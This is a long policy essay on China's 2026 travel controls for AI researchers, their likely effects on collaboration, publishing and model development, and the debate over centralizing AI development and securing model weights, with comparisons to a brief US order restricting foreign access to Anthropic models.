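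The next test of the controls is NeurIPS 2026, which opens in Sydney on 6 December and will also have sites in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) reports that Liu Tieyan will be the first invited speaker from a mainland Chinese university or research institute. Attendance by staff of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot would be more informative than his, because the reported approval requirement covers people at private companies.

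In 2012 a hurricane forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting at the last minute, creating a natural experiment on the effects of missing a conference. Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, compared people who had planned to attend with participants in a similar conference that went ahead. The cancellation reduced a person's chance of later writing a paper with another participant by 16%. Most pairs of participants never write together, so this is a modest loss, though it could add up for a researcher who misses every foreign conference for years.

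### The dispute over NeurIPS

In March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook that appeared to bar papers from any organization under US sanctions. It linked to a broad government database that lists dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China. The organizers withdrew the rule after four days, apologized and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. They said they had meant only a narrower list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

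By then, senior researchers in China had resigned from roles at the conference, and the China Computer Federation, the country's main computing society, had urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an official federation of scientific societies, accused the organizers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as quoted in Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026).

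CAST withdrew funding for scientists who wanted to attend NeurIPS 2026. Even after the apology, it refused to count papers accepted there as achievements when assessing scientists' work. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the paper review in earlier years told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers.

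This dispute is the best evidence of Chinese researchers avoiding foreign contact in 2026, but it is not evidence about travel approval, because it began with an American rule and the pressure came from scientific bodies. It shows how researchers behave when they are unsure what the authorities want, since CAST had not forbidden anyone to submit a paper.

### Joint projects and foreign feedback

Joint research between China and the United States weakened long before the travel controls. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that the two countries' partnership in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. An undated analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a US research-data project, found that jointly written AI articles rose 3%, more slowly than in earlier years. Both findings can be true, because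 the number of joint papers can grow while their share of the field shrinks.

Researchers in the United States have also pulled back from collaborating with China. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, said that colleagues worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a large public university said he could hardly find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University any more. A fall in joint papers after 2026 would therefore not by itself show that China's controls were the cause.

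Fewer joint projects probably mean weaker research. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 350,000 AI scientists and 5 million papers, and found that joint papers had more impact than similar papers from one country alone. This comparison cannot rule out that stronger teams are more likely to find foreign partners.

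Order 837 could discourage some projects. Its limits on sending staff and technical guidance abroad concern exports that China prohibits, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, so an ordinary academic visit would not normally fall under them. But a company lawyer unsure whether a training method is on the prohibited list may advise an engineer to turn down a visiting post, although no such case is publicly known.

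Foreign feedback has been easier to maintain from inside China. Eight outside specialists reviewed DeepSeek's paper on R1 before *Nature* published it in September 2025. The review took place in the months after The Information reported that some of the company's staff could no longer travel freely. In response to the reviewers, the team explained more about its training data and the model's safety. Developers abroad also test open-weight models and report faults without meeting the people who built them.

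Researchers lose informal feedback, such as a warning over dinner that another laboratory tried the same idea and gave up. Such a conversation could save months of work, but it leaves no record, so its loss would not show up in publication counts. Lost contact between Chinese and foreign safety researchers is similarly hard to trace, and there seems to be no documented case of a meeting that the travel controls prevented.

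### How much time do approvals take?

Staff on the list need permission from the central authorities in Beijing even for short private trips, according to *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, a September 2026 article in the Slovenian magazine Monitor. This creates more paperwork than a rule covering only business trips would, but no company has said how much time it takes.

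The paperwork itself probably takes little time. If 50 people at a company each take two foreign trips a year, and each application takes the traveler and a manager a combined six hours, the total is 600 hours a year, about a third of one full-time job.

Waiting for permission to travel would do more harm. Researchers often learn that a paper has been accepted only about two months before the conference, and they may also need a foreign visa in that time, so an approval that takes six weeks could have the same effect as a refusal. Delays could also harm business, since a founder who cannot commit to being in Singapore next week may lose a customer or have to send someone who knows less. These harms are plausible, but so far they are only predictions.

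### Are companies publishing less?

Chinese institutions produced a large share of the field's papers in early 2026. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in April, they supplied about 40% of author affiliations on ordinary papers and 30% on the few chosen for talks, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026). American institutions supplied about 30% and 40%, respectively. The South China Morning Post reported a mainland Chinese share of about 44%, but only among the 50 institutions that contributed most.

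These numbers are a baseline for measuring the controls' effect in later years, because authors submitted their ICLR papers in autumn 2025, before the reported approval requirement spread beyond DeepSeek. They are also hard to compare with the numbers for the previous NeurIPS, because Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) took those affiliations from authors' online profiles, while the ICLR analysis took them from the papers.

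Conference papers also reveal little about what a company keeps secret. Alibaba could publish 170 papers on medical AI, video generation and online shopping while holding back the one method that made its best language model cheaper to train. A better measure would track how much the technical reports for major models disclose about training data, computing power and failed approaches. No one seems to have published such a series for Chinese developers.

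The available examples point both ways. DeepSeek and Moonshot still release weights, while Alibaba still keeps its Max models closed.

The export rules could make engineers more careful about what they publish from now on. The October draft exempts technology that is already public, but this does not clearly help an author who wants to be the first to publish a method. Under Order 841, a breach of technology rules can lead to an exit ban, so an engineer may leave out a paragraph whose legal status is unclear, and readers would not know it was missing.

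### What happened after earlier breaks in contact?

The First World War caused a much sharper break. Scientists in the warring countries lost access to one another's journals, and afterwards Allied scientists boycotted German and Austrian colleagues until the mid-1920s. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compared scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from abroad with scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from home. After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

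Most of that mechanism is missing in AI today. A Chinese engineer forbidden to travel abroad can still read a new American paper within minutes of its release and download any open-weight model. The wartime result is therefore best read as an upper limit on the effect travel controls alone could have. It would be more comparable to the present if the best research stopped appearing in papers. Leading American developers already keep many of their methods secret, so more of what a Chinese engineer would want to know is shared only in conversation.

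Google's withdrawal from mainland China in 2010 is a milder comparison. *Shadow of the Great Firewall* (Zheng and Wang, 2020) compared patents by inventors in mainland China with those by inventors in nearby places that kept normal access to the search engine. After the withdrawal, mainland inventors drew on a narrower range of knowledge, and the economic value of their inventions fell by about 8%. The effect was smaller for inventors with large networks of collaborators.

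That shock disrupted ordinary access to information across a whole country, while travel approval affects far fewer people and doesn't restrict access to published work. But inventors seem to have used personal contacts to replace information they could no longer find online, and travel controls restrict contact among the people with the most valuable networks.

The closest comparison comes from research on the China Initiative, a US Justice Department program against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Many of its cases involved scientists of Chinese descent. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compares researchers before and after relations between the two countries worsened. The output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2% to 6% relative to their peers. Researchers in China cited American work much less, yet their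 average number of publications did not fall.

This last result is encouraging for Beijing because it concerns researchers in China at a time when papers were already online. But it covers science in general, and the number of papers can stay level while their quality drops. Publication counts also leave out things Chinese AI companies care about, such as how quickly they can train the next model.

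### Chips or travel?

Developers complain much more about access to chips than about state controls. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the US export controls introduced in October 2022 had only a modest effect at first because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. Later, many companies rented computing power in data centers abroad.

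The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all of that overseas computing power. The forecast warrants some caution because the company has an interest in making US restrictions look harmful, or in lowering expectations for its next model.

The estimate still gives a sense of scale. If losing overseas computing would double Moonshot's gap to a year, the gap is about six months today. Travel controls that slowed all of the company's research by 10%, a severe effect by the standard of the China Initiative studies, would widen it to about six months and three weeks. To do as much harm as losing overseas computing, the controls would have to halve the speed of the company's research.

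The best-documented delay at DeepSeek also involved chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had postponed a new model after repeatedly failing to train it on Huawei chips, which the authorities had encouraged it to use instead of Nvidia's. If the report is right, the state's industrial policy set DeepSeek back by months. There is no comparable account of delays caused by the travel rules.

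A company with few chips can run fewer experiments, so it has more to gain from hearing which experiments failed elsewhere. Travel controls may therefore hurt Chinese developers more than they would hurt an American company with plenty of computing power.

Model releases have not obviously slowed so far. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 came out the same week in April 2026, according to AI World, and Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro later in the year. Ma and Yang wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in September that every few months a Chinese open-weight model still follows closely behind a new American one. DeepSeek is the most useful case because its restrictions had been in place for about a year when it released V4.

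This is good evidence against large, immediate harm to research. It doesn't rule out a small harm, because nobody knows what the same companies would have released without the controls. The engineers who built the 2026 models also drew on ideas and friendships from years when they could travel more easily.

### A small list or a chilling effect?

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) describes travel controls on a short list of strategically important people. Defenders of the controls can argue that such a list protects the most valuable know-how while leaving nearly everyone else free to travel. The turnout in Seoul fits this argument. If most Chinese AI employees had been afraid to go abroad in July, companies could hardly have filled so many booths and dinners with technical staff.

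Restricting travel for only a few people can still do considerable harm to research if they are leading researchers. In the study of the First World War, the most productive scientists suffered the largest absolute losses. Someone who leads the training of a major model probably gains more from one frank conversation with a foreign counterpart than a new graduate gains from a week of lectures. That person also has the most to give away, so blocking the same few trips causes most of the harm to research and provides most of the security benefit.

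Researchers who are not on the list may also become more cautious, because they do not know who is on it or how to stay off it. The US China Initiative shows how far fear can spread beyond the people a government pursues. Prosecutors charged a few dozen academics at most, but *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 1,304 US faculty members of Chinese descent, found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and about 65% were worried about working with partners in China. The figures for Chinese engineers would probably be lower, because people with stronger fears may have been more willing to answer the survey, and a refused trip is far less frightening than a criminal trial.

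China has also limited scholars' contact with foreigners in fields with no military use. Michigan Public's *China tightens restrictions and bars scholars from international conferences* (2022) reports that at least five scholars based in China could not take part in an Asian studies conference in Honolulu that year. A young AI researcher who knows of such cases may turn down an invitation without asking for permission.

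The evidence for 2026 supports the controls' defenders on how many people were directly affected. It is weaker on how many held back out of caution, because people who decide not to apply, submit or accept an invitation leave almost no trace. An anonymous survey could ask engineers at Chinese companies whether they had turned down a foreign trip in the past year, and whether anyone had told them to. If many had done so without being told to, uncertainty about who is on the list would be doing more harm than the approvals themselves. Officials could then reduce that harm by privately telling each researcher whether the requirement applies to them and how long an answer takes.

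## Does China's experience support centralizing AI development for security?

China's experience gives only limited support for centralizing AI development, because China has centralized some permissions but not development. Rival private companies still build the leading models, and several ministries, provinces and employers apply the controls. China's experience does show that governments have reason to worry about people taking know-how with them when they leave, but most measures that would protect a model don't require the power to stop anyone from leaving.

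### Who runs what?

Private companies have dominated AI model development and deployment in China since 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, which analyzes the official register of models. These companies compete hard. After Moonshot released a large open model that was good at programming in July 2025, Alibaba improved its Qwen model within about a week, according to Advisor Perspectives' *China's AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies* (2025). Alibaba could learn from Moonshot's model as soon as it was public, whereas in a state-run project a manager would decide which teams could see each other's work.

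Responsibility for the controls is also divided, and no single body seems to be in charge of protecting AI technology. The Ministry of Commerce led the mid-2026 talks on foreign access to models, the state planner undid the Manus sale, and the CAC investigated the prompts sent to Claude. Zhejiang province reportedly screened DeepSeek's investors, and DeepSeek's parent company reportedly held the passports.

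The state also did not train most of the people it now wants to keep. Many of China's leading AI specialists rose to prominence after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, mainly at large technology companies and private start-ups, according to Bloomberg's account in InternetUA. Officials therefore had to extend controls designed for nuclear scientists and state executives to people who had never worked for the government.

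The system may be becoming more centralized. According to War on the Rocks, a US national security website, Beijing gave AI companies a fair amount of freedom and softened its 2023 rules on generative AI under industry pressure, but later took back some of that freedom. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, a top priority of an increasingly centralized Party planning system. Such planning is compatible with fierce competition, since the Party can choose the goal and let companies race to reach it.

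### A chip project that the state does run

China's secret program to build advanced chip-making machines is much closer to a centralized project. In a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, former engineers of the Dutch company ASML built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which uses light to etch tiny circuits onto silicon. They finished it in early 2025, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes.

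| | Leading AI models | Lithography project |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Competing private companies | A state program that Huawei helps coordinate |
| What the public sees | Products, papers and often the weights | Nothing official |
| Reported controls on staff | Approval for foreign trips | False names and a ban on revealing the work |
| Results | Models that people use worldwide | A prototype that had made no working chips by December 2025 |

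The evidence that recruits used false names is fairly good. One source told Reuters that a recruit received an identity card in another name and recognized former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. A second person independently confirmed the false cards. Chinese authorities and Huawei did not respond to Reuters.

Reuters also reports that staff on Huawei's semiconductor teams often sleep at work and are not allowed to go home during the week, and that those with more sensitive tasks have limited access to their phones. It does not say that these rules apply in the Shenzhen laboratory. Cameras film the desks of about 100 recent graduates who take apart and rebuild machine parts, but the stated purpose is to record how they do it, not to catch spies.

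China's project to reverse-engineer ASML's chipmaking machine offers some support for controlling people. ASML lets only selected employees see its most sensitive knowledge, makes staff sign confidentiality agreements and has sued over stolen secrets. China still got much of the know-how it needed by hiring ASML veterans, including recent retirees. Reuters' sources thought reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. China's recruitment drive for chip experts abroad offered signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan, or about $420,000.

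But the Shenzhen project did not stay secret. People with knowledge of it described it to a foreign news agency within a year of the prototype's completion. The team still lacked optical parts as good as those from the German supplier Zeiss, and people close to the project did not expect working chips until about 2030. Someone who steals model weights needs only a suitable data center to use them, so isolating engineers in a laboratory is no substitute for protecting the servers.

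### "Only states can resist states"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for government-run AI security in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, before the reported Chinese travel controls. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he argues that only a few dozen people at a company need to know the crucial details of a given advance, few enough to vet, separate into teams and monitor. He says that resisting a top-priority Chinese operation would take more, including data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. He cites a security expert who thought only something like a government project could reduce the risk of theft below 10%.

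In *The Project*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so researchers would not have to become government employees. He expected the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily by 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site. He presented this mainly as a forecast. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that no such merger had happened by May 2026, but the deadline had not passed.

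In the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which China centralizes AI research first. They call much of it guesswork. In their story, the Chinese leadership begins nationalizing AI research in mid-2026. The best researchers gradually join a single group led by a fictional company, DeepCent, and move to guarded homes and offices beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. China then steals an American model, and American cyberattacks do little damage because the site has cut its outside connections and separated its teams.

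Real Chinese companies were still competing with one another in late 2026, so the current controls are not evidence that a merger like DeepCent's would work. Even in the scenario, the defenses that stop the American attack protect computers, and nothing tests whether the guarded housing prevents leaks.

Supporters can still argue that a country with looser rules will fall behind a rival that can lock down its people. A simple formula shows how this might happen:

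lead = *P* × (1 − *s*) − *Q* × (1 − *r*)

Here *P* and *Q* are the progress that the home country and its rival make in a year, *s* is the share of the home country's discoveries that the rival obtains, and *r* is the share of the rival's discoveries that the home country obtains. When China, as the rival, locks down its researchers, *r* falls and the home country's lead shrinks. But the benefit of reducing *s* doesn't depend on *r*. The home country's reason to improve security is therefore China's ability to steal, which existed before the travel controls.

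The formula can also be used to test Aschenbrenner's claim that security is worth a 10% slowdown. He compares keeping 90% of a country's progress with keeping none, because he assumes that rivals will otherwise steal everything. If *P* is 100 and a rival now obtains half of it, the first part of the lead is 50. Security that slows research by 10% and cuts the rival's share to 40% raises this to 54. If it cuts the share only to 45%, the result is 49.5, slightly less than with no added security.

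The value of strict security depends on how much is leaking now. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, assume that China already knows all the important training methods of American developers. They interviewed more than 100 specialists for Gladstone AI, a US consultancy, but most of their evidence on theft comes from unnamed sources. They also point out that US intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, while Chinese agencies face no such limit.

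One of their stories suggests that travel approval could also help China acquire secrets. A former senior US official told them that Chinese students in Berkeley panicked during a power cut because they might miss a compulsory check-in, and suggested that a relative at home could then lose medicine or a travel approval. This is one unnamed person's account, but a state that decides whether someone's family may travel can put pressure on that person abroad. An American exit ban would not remove this pressure.

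### What do critics of centralization say?

Critics can point out that China's control over people doesn't show that its systems are secure. DeepSeek left a database open to the internet shortly before the reported passport controls began. Other governments also lose secrets they badly want to keep. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* cites the F-35 fighter jet as an example. Aschenbrenner concedes that governments have an imperfect record but thinks only they have the legal powers and expertise to stop the best foreign spies.

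Merging companies' work would leave fewer places to defend but make a failure more damaging. If five developers each faced an independent 10% risk of losing a model in a given year, the chance of at least one loss would be about 41%. A single state project with a 5% risk would be robbed much less often, but a thief could take everyone's best work. Centralization looks better if one stolen model is enough to erase a country's lead, and worse if each company holds different secrets.

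According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, security strict enough to protect against the most capable states would also greatly slow research, both on making AI safe and on making it more powerful. But Aschenbrenner argues that a sudden crackdown later would disrupt research more than gradual security improvements now.

Many researchers at American developers are foreign, including many Chinese nationals, whereas Chinese developers rely mostly on people from China. A rule that deterred foreign researchers from coming would therefore do more damage in the United States than in China. Harris and Harris accept that security trades off directly against the depth of technical talent. They propose making it easier to vet foreigners and give them limited access, and they expect many top researchers to tolerate close surveillance because they see their work as a calling. That may be true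 of committed people already in the field, but it may not hold for a student deciding where to move.

Another objection is that treating AI as a national security race encourages other countries to do the same. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his essays help create the dangerous world they claim to predict. Events in mid-2026 partly fit this worry. Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to Chinese models when they reportedly feared that Washington might use Mythos against China. No source shows that American policy caused these discussions, though, and Beijing had its own reasons to keep valuable technology at home.

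A government can also use its power over AI companies in disputes that have nothing to do with theft. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* recounts how, in February 2026, the US defense department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to change Anthropic's terms of service. The department then labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Supporters of centralization respond that leaving such powerful technology to company executives is dangerous too. Aschenbrenner thinks elected governments, courts and established military rules are better checks than a company's board. His argument is hard to apply to China, where the Communist Party controls both the government and the courts.

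### The American order of June 2026

The United States has also briefly imposed a sweeping control. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

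The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could find. Reuters later reported a broader American fear that foreign military intelligence services might misuse the models.

The US government did not publish the order or name its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a license for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power for chip exports to China, but never so broadly.

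The department withdrew the controls in a letter dated 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the decision, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks". Anthropic had added safeguards by then. A week later, Mythos was still available only to some trusted US organizations, according to The Straits Times.

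| | US order on Anthropic | Reported Chinese travel approvals | Chinese exit bans under Order 841 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Foreigners' use of two models | Trips by selected staff and some relatives | Leaving China |
| Published rule | Probably the 2018 act, but the order is secret | None identified | Yes |
| How outsiders learn of it | The company announced it the same day | Unnamed sources told reporters | Possibly never |
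| Reasons for the person or company | No details in the letter | Unknown | Written reasons, unless an exception applies |
| Way to challenge it | Limited court review and public criticism | None known | The written notice must explain how |
| End | Public withdrawal after 18 days | None reported | No time limit for technology violations |

The American order and the Chinese travel approvals both began with private instructions issued on national security grounds, and both affected people who had done nothing wrong. But the American order stopped foreigners from using a product, while the Chinese controls can stop people, mainly China's own citizens, from leaving the country.

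On paper, an engineer banned from leaving China under Order 841 should get a fuller explanation than Anthropic did. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the usual law for challenging federal agencies in court, so Anthropic would probably have needed a constitutional claim or an argument that officials had exceeded their powers. The bigger practical difference was that Anthropic could publish the order's main terms, publicly dispute the evidence and call the process unfair on the day the letter arrived. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not confirmed that their staff need permission to travel.

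The order also shows that nationality-based controls would be awkward for an American developer. It barred some of Anthropic's own staff from using the company's newest models, and a longer order could have forced the company to reassign or replace them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

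The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that heavy restrictions on strong AI models are likely to harm security in the long run. People who defend computer systems, many of them foreign, also need access to these models.

### What could a country copy without exit bans?

A government could require every leading developer to restrict who can copy weights, limit outgoing traffic and pass regular security tests. These rules would apply equally to every company, without requiring anyone to get permission for personal travel. Developers can also prepare together. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a cross-industry task force of about 40 people that wants to make RAND's highest security level available to US developers within three years.

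Governments can help companies defend against foreign intruders without taking over the companies. Harris and Harris recommend that the National Security Agency, the US agency for electronic spying and defense, work directly with the leading developers and try to break into their systems to find weaknesses. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* also calls for government help, and warns that intruders might steal a model or sabotage it during training.

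Vetting is more intrusive, but people can refuse it by turning down the job. Harris and Harris want checks on family ties and travel history, continuous monitoring of staff communications, and inspections of personal phones. Some of these measures could be unconstitutional. Vetting could also lead to suspicion of everyone with relatives in China, which would drive away people the developers need.

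A government can require people to report foreign travel without barring them from leaving. Americans with security clearances generally have to report private foreign trips in advance. Someone who ignores the rule can lose the clearance, and often the job, but is still free to leave the country.

The hardest case is an expert who resigns and wants to join a foreign rival. Aschenbrenner's list of security measures includes "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", but he does not say whether he means leaving the job, the site or the country. The US Supreme Court has treated foreign travel as part of constitutional liberty since 1958, but the protection is not absolute. In 1981 the Court let the government revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing agents, though he had been able to challenge the revocation in open court.

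A company could instead pay departing staff to wait before joining a competitor, as many trading firms do. Aschenbrenner himself cites trading firms as private companies that keep very valuable secrets. At the rate of progress RAND reported, after a year a departing researcher's methods would need almost three times as much computing power as the newest ones. California, where most leading American developers are based, generally does not enforce contracts that bar people from joining competitors. So lawmakers would have to allow an exception, or companies would have to keep people on the payroll during the wait.

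Such contracts are weakest once the person is abroad. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with Chinese government support. An exit ban might have kept someone like him from leaving, but it would not have stopped him from sending files abroad.
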